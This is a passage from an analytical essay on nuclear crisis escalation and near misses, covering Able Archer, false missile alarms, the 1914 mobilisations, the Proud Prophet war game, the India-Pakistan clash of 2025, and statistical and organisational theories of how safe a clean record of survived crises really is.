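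The political leadership also showed little sign of alarm. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, would have had to take part in any decision to launch a pre-emptive strike. It had held an emergency meeting after the airliner disaster, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the exercise never came up. Other historians attribute the alleged panic to RYaN, a KGB project to detect preparations for a surprise attack, but Miles shows that RYaN was still a research project in 1983 and that officials did not settle its list of 292 warning indicators until 1986. The claim that RYaN raised an alarm about Able Archer rests mainly on Gordievsky's memory of a telegram that nobody has found in the archives.

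Miles doesn't deny that some Soviet units went on alert, but he explains it as a routine response to a large NATO exercise and a precaution over the November holiday. He adds that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. Frightened leaders would have been unlikely to relax at that moment. But the 1990 board reported that the halt in flying lasted until the 10th and that the alert had ended by the 11th, which would weaken this argument considerably. The dates of the exercise are also in doubt. British intelligence gave 2 to 11 November, but a letter in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) cites an American after-action report that contradicts this.

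Miles has the better evidence about the Politburo. He later argued in War on the Rocks that only Eastern sources, not American intelligence reports, can prove what the Soviet side believed. His case is weaker for the commanders who armed the aircraft. Much of his evidence comes from retired officials, who had little reason to admit to panic, and the KGB's archives remain largely closed. One Soviet source also counts against his view. The National Security Archive notes that in a confidential analysis from February 1984, the General Staff complained that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for real aggression. Perhaps the likeliest reading is that commanders guarded against an attack their political leaders did not expect. The board itself admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was difficult to gauge.

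Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, think that one can learn from such cases without settling whether they were near misses. That is true when the question is whether people noticed the escalation. Even if Miles is right that the danger was small, the Americans running the exercise learned the extent of the Soviet alert only after the exercise was over.

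### Why more information need not help

Roberta Wohlstetter studied an earlier failure of warning in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). Before Japan attacked in December 1941, American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages, and officials had plenty of evidence that war was near. Wohlstetter called evidence of the real danger a *signal*, and the irrelevant or misleading reports around it *noise*. Signals are easy to pick out once everyone knows what happened, but beforehand the same reports fit several explanations, and people tend to choose the one they already believe. Army commanders in Hawaii feared sabotage, so they parked their aircraft close together to guard them, which made the planes easier to bomb.

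The two later cases were similar. The quiet Soviet airfields were consistent with a public holiday, and the Luna launchers were consistent with an army that had conventional rockets. More reports would have added noise as well as signals, and analysts would have interpreted them with the same expectations.

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable because each remedy introduces new errors. Analysts who always assume the worst raise so many false alarms that leaders stop listening, and acting on their warnings can provoke the opponent. Officials can appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view, but colleagues soon learn to discount a person whose job is to disagree. Betts also blamed leaders for often failing to act on the warnings they receive.

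The board called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", which is close to what the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas means by luck. Perroots wrote of the facts he learned later, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given". He might well have recommended a precautionary alert if he had seen the report from Poland. According to Gordievsky, Soviet analysts had predicted that a Western attack would come from a stage of readiness called State Orange, which NATO was simulating at the time. Real American preparations could therefore have looked to them like confirmation that an attack was coming. CIA officials who reviewed the memorandum had the same worry about the next officer in Perroots's position.

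Ignorance may have helped over Cuba too. Heitchue notes that some observers think Kennedy would have found it politically much harder to promise not to invade if Americans had known about the nuclear-armed force that could stay behind. These cases mean that a better view of the danger doesn't by itself make a crisis safer. Ignorance still isn't a good policy, since the same lack of knowledge could have led the United States to send troops ashore against nuclear weapons.

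### False warnings that officers recognised in time

The best evidence that people can read warnings correctly comes from three false alarms. In one, on 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and declared the alarm false.

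On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip made warning displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers followed no sensible pattern, different command posts saw different attacks, and the sensors again detected no missiles. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated both incidents that year, concluded that people had correctly judged the output of the failed machines.

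These recoveries depended on individuals, but not on any one person. Several command posts could compare their displays, and satellites and radars detect missiles in different ways, so a single fault was unlikely to cause a false warning from both.

The outcome of the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 depended much more on one man. A new satellite system reported missiles coming from the United States, which left at most 25 minutes to respond. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, judged the alarm false before radar could confirm or refute it. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that he had partly followed a gut feeling. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently set off the alarm. Petrov believed that colleagues with more conventional military training might have passed it on as real. But he had no authority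 to launch anything, and even if he had reported an attack, his superiors could still have waited for the radar. The General Staff accepted his judgment at once, which Miles takes as a sign that they did not expect an attack, since they would otherwise have questioned it.

In each case, the officers' belief that an attack was unlikely helped them reach the right answer. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm is about 99.9 percent likely to be false. If officers in a crisis put that chance at one in a hundred, they should consider the same alarm about 91 percent likely to be real. The belief that helps officers dismiss false alarms in calm times can therefore disappear in a crisis, when a mistake is most dangerous.

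One such alarm did come during the Cuban crisis. Sagan found that on the morning of 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape had been running when a satellite came over the horizon. Air defence officers established that nothing had been launched only after the predicted time of impact had passed without an explosion.

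## Could leaders stop an escalation once they wanted to?

By the last weekend of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to end it, and they did so within two days. Strategists disagree about how far leaders can count on being able to stop an escalation. Some treat escalation as a series of steps, any of which a leader can decline to take. Others think a crisis can lead to a war that neither government chose. Scott Sagan compared escalation to a staircase in the first view and an escalator in the second.

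### The ladder and the cliff

The best-known model of escalation as a series of steps comes from the American strategist Herman Kahn, in *On Escalation* (1965). He described a ladder of 44 rungs, from a political disagreement to all-out nuclear war, with a decision before each rung. Nuclear weapons are first used at rung 15, and the historian Lawrence Freedman counted almost thirty distinct ways of using them after that, according to Prospect. Kahn wanted to show that a nuclear war might grow gradually, which would give leaders chances to stop even after the first explosion. He thought countries were more likely to reach annihilation through their own choices than by accident.

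Kahn meant his escalation ladder as an aid to studying "the growth and retardation of crises" and warned against treating it as a template, as the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) notes. Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes his complaint that Americans hesitated to use moderate force and then, once committed, were too ready to use "extravagant and uncontrolled force". The same article faults the Cold War writing on escalation, Kahn's included, for relying on rational choice, which might be rare after someone had used a nuclear weapon.

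Even a rational leader may refuse to de-escalate. A government that is losing at the current level of fighting, or that fears for its survival, may consider backing down riskier than continuing. Although a government can escalate on its own, backing down ends the danger only if the opponent stops too.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that if two countries can destroy each other, neither can believably threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because that would be suicide. His answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". He pictured two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can believably threaten to jump, but either can pressure the other to give in by dancing about on the loose gravel, because he might slip and pull them both over.

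A leader may be right that he can end a crisis on any given day and still run a real risk of slipping into a war that neither leader can prevent. Suppose that risk is 2 percent a day. If he waits ten days for the opponent to yield, he has already run a risk of about 18 percent, and ending the crisis on the tenth day does not reduce it. He would be mistaken to expect enough warning of a slip to step back in time.

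Robert Powell criticized the theory from the opposite direction in 1985. If leaders on both sides keep control of their forces, he argued, limited attacks will stay limited, because going further would be irrational. Only an accident or an irrational act could then bring on the disaster, and Powell considered the irrational act so implausible that there was "nothing to be left to chance". If he was right, leaders can justifiably be confident that they could stop, but brinkmanship gives them very little leverage. To frighten an opponent, a leader who believes he can always stop would need the opponent to doubt it.

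In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders can be dangerous even when they keep the final choice about escalation, and they name three sources of risk.

*Accidents* are a familiar way for leaders to lose control of an escalation. Leaders raise the risk when they put more forces on alert or let pilots fly close to the enemy. But an accident seldom starts a war by itself, since somebody still has to decide how to respond. In March 2022 an Indian crew fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. Pauly and McDermott compare accidents to ledges on a cliff, where a climber who has fallen some way, and is perhaps hurt, must choose between climbing back and dropping further. Leaders are more likely to choose wrongly because people at the top of hierarchies tend to overrate both their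 control over events and the unity of their opponent. A leader who overrates the opponent's unity may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. The Soviet officers who shot down the American U-2 over Cuba, for example, had acted without Moscow's permission.

The second source is *self-control*. A leader may panic, want revenge, or act on a false alarm. Leaders differ widely in how well they manage fear and humiliation.

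The third source is *control of others*. Officers may fire without asking, with or without the authority to do so. In a limited war, the opponent also decides how far it escalates. Powell's model holds only if both leaders, and everyone under them who can launch a weapon, behave rationally at the same time.

Pauly and McDermott's argument makes Powell's confidence hard to sustain. But they illustrate their theory with cases and don't measure how often each kind of failure occurs, so their theory can't show how likely a particular leader is to fail. To judge that, we need to look at people who tried to stop an escalation.

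### July and August 1914

A Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, and Austria-Hungary, with German backing, sent Serbia an ultimatum. Serbia accepted most of it. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany read the reply on the morning of 28 July and wrote that it removed every reason for war. He proposed that the Austrians occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital just across the border, as a guarantee of Serbia's promises, and halt there to negotiate.

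About an hour later, before anyone had told Vienna about the proposal, Austria-Hungary declared war. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not telegraph the proposal until that night. He left out the Kaiser's remark that there was no longer a reason for war, and told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold Austria back. The proposal was also impractical because the Austrian army did not expect to be ready to invade before about 12 August, so for two weeks it could not occupy the place where it was supposed to halt.

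By the early hours of 30 July, Bethmann had learned that Britain was likely to join a war against Germany, and he pressed Vienna to accept a similar British proposal. Later that day the chief of the German General Staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged his Austrian counterpart to mobilise against Russia at once. Leopold Berchtold, the Austrian foreign minister, reportedly asked who was in charge in Berlin. Historians still dispute whether, before 30 July, Bethmann had wanted to prevent a European war or had been willing to risk one. If he was willing, he delayed for the first two days because he was reluctant to stop the escalation, and the delay is weak evidence of whether he could have stopped it.

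Tsar Nicholas II of Russia held back general mobilisation for a day. On 29 July 1914 he approved the order, which would prepare the whole army for war against both Austria-Hungary and Germany. That evening, after a conciliatory telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II, he cancelled it and allowed only a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. Officers were already at the telegraph office in St Petersburg, about to send the original order.

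Tsar Nicholas II's generals had no workable plan for a partial mobilisation. They warned that it would disrupt the railways and leave Russia unable to mobilise fully if Germany attacked. On the afternoon of 30 July, the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded Nicholas to restore the order for general mobilisation, which he had cancelled. The chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, had said that once he had the order he would smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him to cancel it again. German planners intended to defeat France before Russia was ready, so each day of Russian mobilisation left them less time to do so. Germany sent Russia an ultimatum on 31 July and declared war the next day.

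On the evening of 1 August a telegram from the German ambassador in London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm told Moltke to send the whole army east, against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men, and that trying would produce a disorderly armed crowd without supplies. Wilhelm did order a halt to the advance into Luxembourg planned for that evening, but a small party had already crossed the border and seized a railway station. A second party drove over to tell them it was a mistake. Late that night a message from King George V made clear that the ambassador had misunderstood, and Wilhelm told Moltke to do as he liked.

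In 1925 General Hermann von Staab, a railway specialist on the General Staff, published a reply to Moltke's claim that the army could not turn east. He argued that the railways could have moved four of Germany's seven western armies east by 15 August. But Staab was defending his service, which he felt Moltke had insulted, and he had years to work out the timetable. The General Staff had stopped updating its plan for a large eastern deployment in 1913, so in practice officers would have had to write a new one during mobilisation. The move was perhaps physically possible, but Wilhelm could not count on it that evening. It would also only have narrowed the war, since Germany would still have been fighting Russia.

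All three attempts came from people who had the formal authority to limit the danger and who, at least when they made them, wanted to. The Tsar could cancel an order before it was carried out. But his and the Kaiser's staffs had not prepared a peacetime plan for anything between full mobilisation and doing nothing, so the point of no return came earlier than it had to.

### Proud Prophet

No two countries have ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so the evidence on whether leaders could stop at a limited exchange comes from war games. The most famous is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon began on 13 June 1983. Frank Jones, a former Defense Department official, reconstructs it in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2026). Several hundred people took part, and Schelling, who had suggested the game, led the umpires. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman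 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the American side's final decisions through stand-ins.

The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet and allied forces then invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar strikes to keep reinforcements from reaching the front.

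After the front stabilised, when it seems a limited nuclear war should have ended, both sides went on to use larger weapons against ports and bridges across Europe. They explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. They then fired long-range weapons at military targets and also hit cities. Western Europe and Poland were in ruins, while the continental United States and the European part of the Soviet Union were untouched. Weinberger then ordered the last stage of NATO's doctrine, massive strikes that included cities. The game ended with half a billion dead.

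The American players had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after a limited strike, much as the planners of 1974 had hoped. According to the official report on the game, signals that one side thought simple and clear were hard for the other to understand. Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, writes that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards abandoned several strategies, including the early use of nuclear weapons.

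But the Pentagon blacked out much of that report, including its findings, before releasing it. The public account depends mainly on Bracken's book, a 2022 interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger, and a magazine article by William Langewiesche. Bracken and Karber were insiders recalling a secret event long afterwards. Americans played the Soviet side, working from Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The game is therefore good evidence that limited strikes failed against American analysts' best guess at Soviet behaviour, but not of how Moscow would have behaved.

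It is also hard to tell whether games overstate or understate the difficulty of stopping an escalation. Chatham House researchers worry that simulations can make military staff too comfortable with nuclear weapons, which might lead players to use them more freely than they would in a war. But they also note that scripted exercises leave out much of the uncertainty of a real crisis, which would probably make stopping harder. Jones mentions games in 2004 and 2018 that ended in a similar way. According to the summary published with the audio version of *The Secret Pentagon War Game That Offers a Stark Warning* (Langewiesche, 2024), nuclear escalation "inevitably spirals out of control". A handful of games cannot establish that, but they do show experienced officials following an existing plan for limited nuclear war and failing to keep it limited, which is reason enough not to rely on such a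 plan.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Within three weeks, the two nuclear-armed countries had fought their most serious battle in decades and stopped.

- **7 May:** India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure, in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and called the attack "non-escalatory". Pakistan said it shot down five Indian jets. India later admitted losses without giving a number.
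- **8 May:** India attacked Pakistani air defences, saying that Pakistan had sent drones and missiles against Indian bases overnight. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said the war was "fundamentally none of our business".
- **9 May:** Vance telephoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to urge restraint.
- **10 May, morning:** Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, next to the capital. Pakistan attacked Indian bases. Pakistani officials let it be known that the body in charge of nuclear weapons would meet, and the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called Pakistan's army chief.
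- **10 May, afternoon:** The two armies' directors of military operations spoke at 3:35 p.m. Indian time and agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did.
- **10–12 May:** Each side accused the other of violations during the first night, after which the fighting died down. The two directors spoke again on 12 May.

The United States, India and Pakistan disagree about who ended the fighting. Trump said the United States had mediated through a long night of talks, and later that he had used trade as pressure. Pakistan thanked him and nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. India maintained that the two militaries had agreed to the ceasefire directly, at Pakistan's request, and that trade never came up. Pakistan's military spokesman denied that Pakistan had asked for a ceasefire.

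Both governments had domestic reasons for their versions, since India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir and Pakistan has long sought it. But which version is right affects how much confidence the outcome justifies. If a direct call between two officers was enough, India and Pakistan can use one again, but if stopping the fighting took American pressure, their safety depends partly on the United States, which had said two days earlier that the war was not its business.

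Indian and Pakistani leaders also drew different conclusions about controlling escalation. Modi said on 12 May that India had only paused its operations and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer, said at the end of May that there was a lot of space below the nuclear threshold and that both sides had behaved rationally. His Pakistani counterpart, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, agreed that neither side had moved towards nuclear use. But he warned that a future conflict would not stay confined to the disputed territory, and that outsiders would have less time to intervene before serious damage occurred.

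Chauhan may be right about May 2025. The danger is in using that success to justify starting the next crisis at a higher level of force. During the 1999 war in Kashmir's Kargil district, India kept its forces from crossing the Line of Control that divides the region. In 2019 its aircraft bombed a target inside Pakistan proper, and in 2025 it hit air bases near the capital. Each crisis ended in time, but India was willing to go further after each one.

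### When control is likelier

Nuclear-armed states have ended every crisis so far without using a nuclear weapon. Optimists attribute this to how destructive a war would be. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* recounts Kenneth Waltz's argument that as war between nuclear rivals becomes more destructive, its probability "approaches zero". The political scientist Joseph Nye argued that leaders with nuclear weapons can see the ruin a war would bring, as if in a crystal ball, while the emperors of 1914 could not foresee what war would do to them.

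On this view, fear restrains leaders early, well before they need to stop at the last moment. Chatham House dates the turning point of the Cuban missile crisis to when each leader became seriously worried about losing control. In 1999 the Indian army chief told Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee that he might need to open a second front against Pakistan. Vajpayee looked shocked and reminded him that Pakistan had a nuclear bomb. India kept to its side of the Line of Control, although this meant heavier casualties.

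This is a good argument, but it supports a low *p* (the chance that an escalation starts) more than a high *s* (the chance of stopping one in time). It can also undermine itself, because leaders who become sure that they can stop have less reason to be afraid. Fear helped to keep the 1999 war between India and Pakistan small, but it did not prevent the war, which came a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons.

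Nuclear crises also differ from one another, most importantly in whether either side would gain by using nuclear weapons first and whether the leaders can control their forces.

| Gain from using nuclear weapons first? | Can leaders control escalation? | Example | Main nuclear danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | India and China at Doklam, 2017 | Very little |
| Yes | Yes | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 | A deliberate first strike |
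| No | No | Cuba, 1962 | Events get out of hand |
| Yes | No | A possible war between the United States and North Korea | Both |

Leaders are more likely to control an escalation when a few people have firm command of the weapons, each side knows which actions the other would treat as intolerable, the fighting stays away from nuclear forces, and the leaders can talk to each other quickly. None of these conditions held in the Cuban missile crisis, when official messages between Washington and Moscow took about six hours to deliver. Conditions were much better in the Kargil conflict, although Pakistan gave its officers more authority over nuclear weapons than India did. The fighting stayed in one remote area, the Line of Control was an obvious limit, and several foreign governments carried messages.

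In May 2025 India and Pakistan could still communicate, but India crossed the old limit on the first night and they had not agreed on a new one. The fighting also moved closer to the nuclear forces. Nur Khan air base is near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's arsenal. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to the Pakistani prime minister, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian missile heading for the base carried a nuclear warhead.

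## What does surviving past crises prove?

No crisis between nuclear-armed states has ended in nuclear war. This is evidence that leaders know how to manage such crises, but the record is short, so the evidence is weaker than most people expect.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose 20 comparable crises have all ended safely, and let *s* again be the chance of stopping in time. The chance of 20 safe endings in a row is *s* multiplied by itself 20 times. Statisticians conventionally start to doubt a hypothesis when it gives the observed result less than a 5 percent chance. Setting *s*²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives

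1 − *s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

At the 95 percent confidence level, the record is therefore compatible with a 14 percent risk of disaster in each crisis. At that risk, the next five crises would probably include at least one disaster.

The 14 percent is an upper limit, not a best guess. A risk of 3.4 percent per crisis would give an even chance of the same record, and a risk of zero fits the record best. But showing by the same method that the risk is below 1 percent would take about 300 crises, all survived.

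Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, counts years instead of crises. He starts in 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, and finds 66 years without a nuclear war. The same formula then gives an upper limit of about 4.4 percent a year. Hellman's own estimate is roughly 1 percent, which would make a nuclear war within an 85-year lifetime more likely than not. He thinks 10 percent a year is too high because the world has survived so long, and 0.1 percent is too low because a thousand years would include about 15 crises like the Cuban one, at least one of which would probably end in war. The record supports ruling out 10 percent, but ruling out 0.1 percent depends on his judgment of how dangerous the 1962 crisis was.

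### Unequal and connected crises

The calculation for 20 crises wrongly assumes both that each crisis carries the same risk and that their outcomes are independent. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the risk over those 66 years, though it was only 0.13 percent of the time.

If the risks differ between crises, 14 percent is still the upper limit for the average, but the risk in a single crisis can be much higher. Suppose 19 of the 20 crises carried no risk and the other had a 50 percent risk. There would still be a 50 percent chance that all 20 ended safely. A record of mostly mild crises is therefore weak evidence that the next severe one will end safely.

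The record is weaker evidence if the crises were connected. Suppose the 20 crises fall into five groups, and in each group one leader's character decided every outcome. The record then contains only five independent tests, and the upper limit rises to 45 percent. Governments can also learn from crises. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, so judging by the crises before it may overstate the later danger. But success can make governments bolder, as when India used more force in each crisis with Pakistan, which makes earlier crises a poor guide to the next.

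Some crises also end safely without anyone having to pull back. If Miles is right that Moscow never expected an attack during Able Archer, the episode was tense but is not evidence that leaders can stop escalation in time.

### Whether survivors see a biased record

If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. They were writing about natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

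In one example, a supervolcano has a 50 percent chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 periods, 50 would pass quietly, 5 would have an eruption with survivors, and 45 would end in extinction. Someone who looked only at the 55 periods that people survived would find an eruption in 1 of every 11, while the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

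Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. Humanity would have had about 6 chances in a million of surviving 20 periods if eruptions came in half of them, but an 18 percent chance if eruptions came in one period out of 11. Survival alone therefore favours the lower rate by about 28,000 to 1. Thomas shows that accounting for both survival and the number of past eruptions gives an estimate equal to the observed frequency.

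He compares this to a man who tosses a coin to find out whether it is biased, and whose dog sometimes barks when it lands heads. The man has counted the heads himself, so although the dog's never barking would otherwise suggest there were few, it adds nothing to what he knows about the coin. Similarly, once people know how many eruptions there were, learning that none was fatal adds nothing to what they know about how often eruptions occur.

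Thomas expects people to keep disputing one of his premises, that we should reason about chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people ever exist. The dispute matters less for nuclear crises, because the supposed bias shrinks as the chance of survival rises, and most nuclear wars would leave someone to record them. The simple calculation probably needs no correction.

### How people read near misses

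A system that has never had a disaster may still have had smaller failures that reveal the risk of one. Until July 2000 no one had died in a crash of the supersonic airliner Concorde, which made it look like the safest airliner. But its tyres failed 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures punctured a fuel tank. In the crash that month, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured, and the fuel caught fire. Hellman compares a near miss to a tossed coin that teeters on its edge before it falls the right way, and he thinks that studying the earlier failures might have led the airlines to ground the fleet.

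Many people judge a near miss much as they would a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss, or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as favourably as the successful one, and their ratings of the failed manager differed significantly from both.

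In a second set of studies, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley checked whether participants had simply lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, which might be reasonable if a narrow escape is slight evidence of safety. They concluded that the danger felt smaller to people even when they had not lowered that estimate. An organisation that asks its staff only for a probability could therefore miss that they feel safer.

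Whether a near miss makes people less cautious depends on its details. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes a hurricane experiment in which people who heard about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing. A near miss with conspicuous bad consequences did not have this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling.

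Even obvious luck can have this effect. In *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed five coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. Payments ranged from 25 cents for betting on none to $8 for betting on all five. With a fair coin, the $2 bet on at least three pays best on average, whatever happened before, but people who had guessed well the first time made riskier bets. The evidence from gambling is more mixed. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* reports that narrowly avoiding a loss made gamblers feel luckier, but near misses overall did not change how much they bet.

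### How damage became normal at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and described how a whole organisation can get used to near misses. A rubber seal in one of the shuttle's booster rockets failed, and all seven people aboard died. According to Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made*, NASA managers had known since 1977 that these seals worked poorly in the cold. Engineers had also found damaged seals after earlier launches.

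In Vaughan's account, engineers at first treated the damage as a departure from the design. They analysed it, judged it tolerable and approved the next flight. The shuttle's safe return then became part of the argument for accepting similar or slightly worse damage. Literary Hub's *How We Prepare for the Worst Case Scenario* quotes her as writing that such behaviour, repeated without catastrophe, "becomes the social norm". She called this process the *normalization of deviance*. It is hard for the people involved to notice because it doesn't require anyone to break a rule or knowingly gamble with lives.

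Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a crew. By the formula above, that record was compatible with a risk of nearly 12 percent per launch. The history of seal damage was much more informative. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found damage on all four flights with seal temperatures of about 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. Challenger launched on a morning that was close to freezing. The night before, engineers and managers had compared only the flights with damage, so they missed the link between cold and damage.

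NASA later repeated the mistake with a different part. Falling foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven launches before it fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003, according to ScienceBlog.

### Why luck dropped out of the story of 1962

Leaders know about the Cuban missile crisis mostly from books and teaching, so what they learn from it depends on how others tell it. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas gives three reasons why the part played by luck has had so little influence on later thinking. He uses "luck" to mean, roughly, that the world escaped for reasons other than anyone's control over events.

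Many writers acknowledge luck and then argue as if leaders had been in complete control. An author may write that the world was lucky in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, then derive rules of crisis management from Kennedy's decisions as though those decisions explained the outcome.

Scholars also tend to reject counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would have happened if some detail had been different. They have a point, since nobody can rerun October 1962. But the claim that Kennedy's caution prevented a war is also counterfactual. Historians who accept it should also consider what might have happened if a Soviet submarine captain had acted differently.

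In some countries, people never felt that they might die during the crisis. Officials there grow up with a story about a successful negotiation, so they have less reason to look for what nearly went wrong.

Pelopidas explains how people could overlook luck, but doesn't show how much luck there was. Attempts to estimate it are unreliable. Hellman suggests that a 25 percent chance of the submarine B-59 using its nuclear torpedo would not be unreasonable, because one of two officers reportedly wanted to fire. That is a very small sample from a disputed account.

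### Safeguards that worked

Near misses can also be read more hopefully. Organisations install safeguards because they expect faults, so when a safeguard catches a fault, that is evidence it works. On this view, the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended harmlessly because officers checked their sensors as they were supposed to, rather than by luck.

The argument is sound, but it needs more cases than history has supplied. Counting Petrov's alarm in 1983, officers correctly dismissed three out of three alarms. By the same formula, three successes are compatible with a 63 percent chance of failure each time. Each alarm also shows that the warning system can falsely report an attack, which should raise our estimate of how often people will need the safeguard.

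What stopped the danger also matters. Other officers can repeat a sensor check, but they may not share Petrov's gut feeling. The Vandenberg test launch during the Cuban crisis involved no safeguard, and did no harm because nobody in Moscow took it for an attack.

Other cases are harder to classify. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American superior's order because he feared it could lead to fighting with Russian troops at Pristina airport. He told his superior, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." The chain of command may have had a working check, or it may have been luck that he held the post that day. To decide, one would have to know how other officers in his position would have acted.

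### Two theories of safety

Scott Sagan took up this problem in *The Limits of Safety* by comparing two theories about dangerous organisations. *High-reliability theory* grew out of work by researchers at Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, an expert whom investigators call in after disasters (Luce, 2019, *The Opposite of Complacent*). According to this theory, people can run hazardous technology safely for long periods if leaders put safety first, install backups, let front-line staff make decisions, train constantly and learn from mistakes.

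In *normal accident theory*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and where one failure quickly sets off the next. Backups can make such a system harder to understand, and staff who fear blame may hide their mistakes.

A few decades without disaster could be the result of either skill or luck, so Sagan looked at how organisations had handled their near misses. If skill had prevented disaster, one would expect planned safeguards to have caught faults, honest reports to have followed, and repairs to have stopped the same faults from recurring. If luck had prevented it, one would expect unplanned escapes, concealed mistakes, repeated faults, and safety measures that created new dangers.

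He found a good deal of the latter. The Air Force, for example, kept a B-52 bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, the backup could have created what looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Faults also recurred. A test tape caused a false report of a missile from Cuba in 1962, and 17 years later training data appeared on live screens as an attack.

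Sagan concluded that the history of American nuclear weapons fits normal accident theory better than high reliability theory. An investigator who searches archives for failures will find them, but will find few records of the days when safeguards worked, so we can't estimate the failure rate from his cases. The repeated faults are harder to dismiss, because they are evidence that organisations failed to learn even when they had the strongest reasons to.

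Reliability can also change within one organisation. ScienceBlog reports that NASA staff recorded near misses better and made more use of them when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. Columbia flew when reporting was low. A long record therefore supports confidence only while the habits that produced it last. Outsiders can check those habits only if they can see the organisation's near misses, and nuclear commands usually keep theirs secret.

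## How well do software teams notice and undo failures?

Software companies are more open about their failures than nuclear commands are. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test for automatic repair tools, uses 950 public incident reports from five large cloud systems, which provide software and computing power over the internet. In this field, an *incident* is a failure or suspected failure for which engineers open a case and record what they did.

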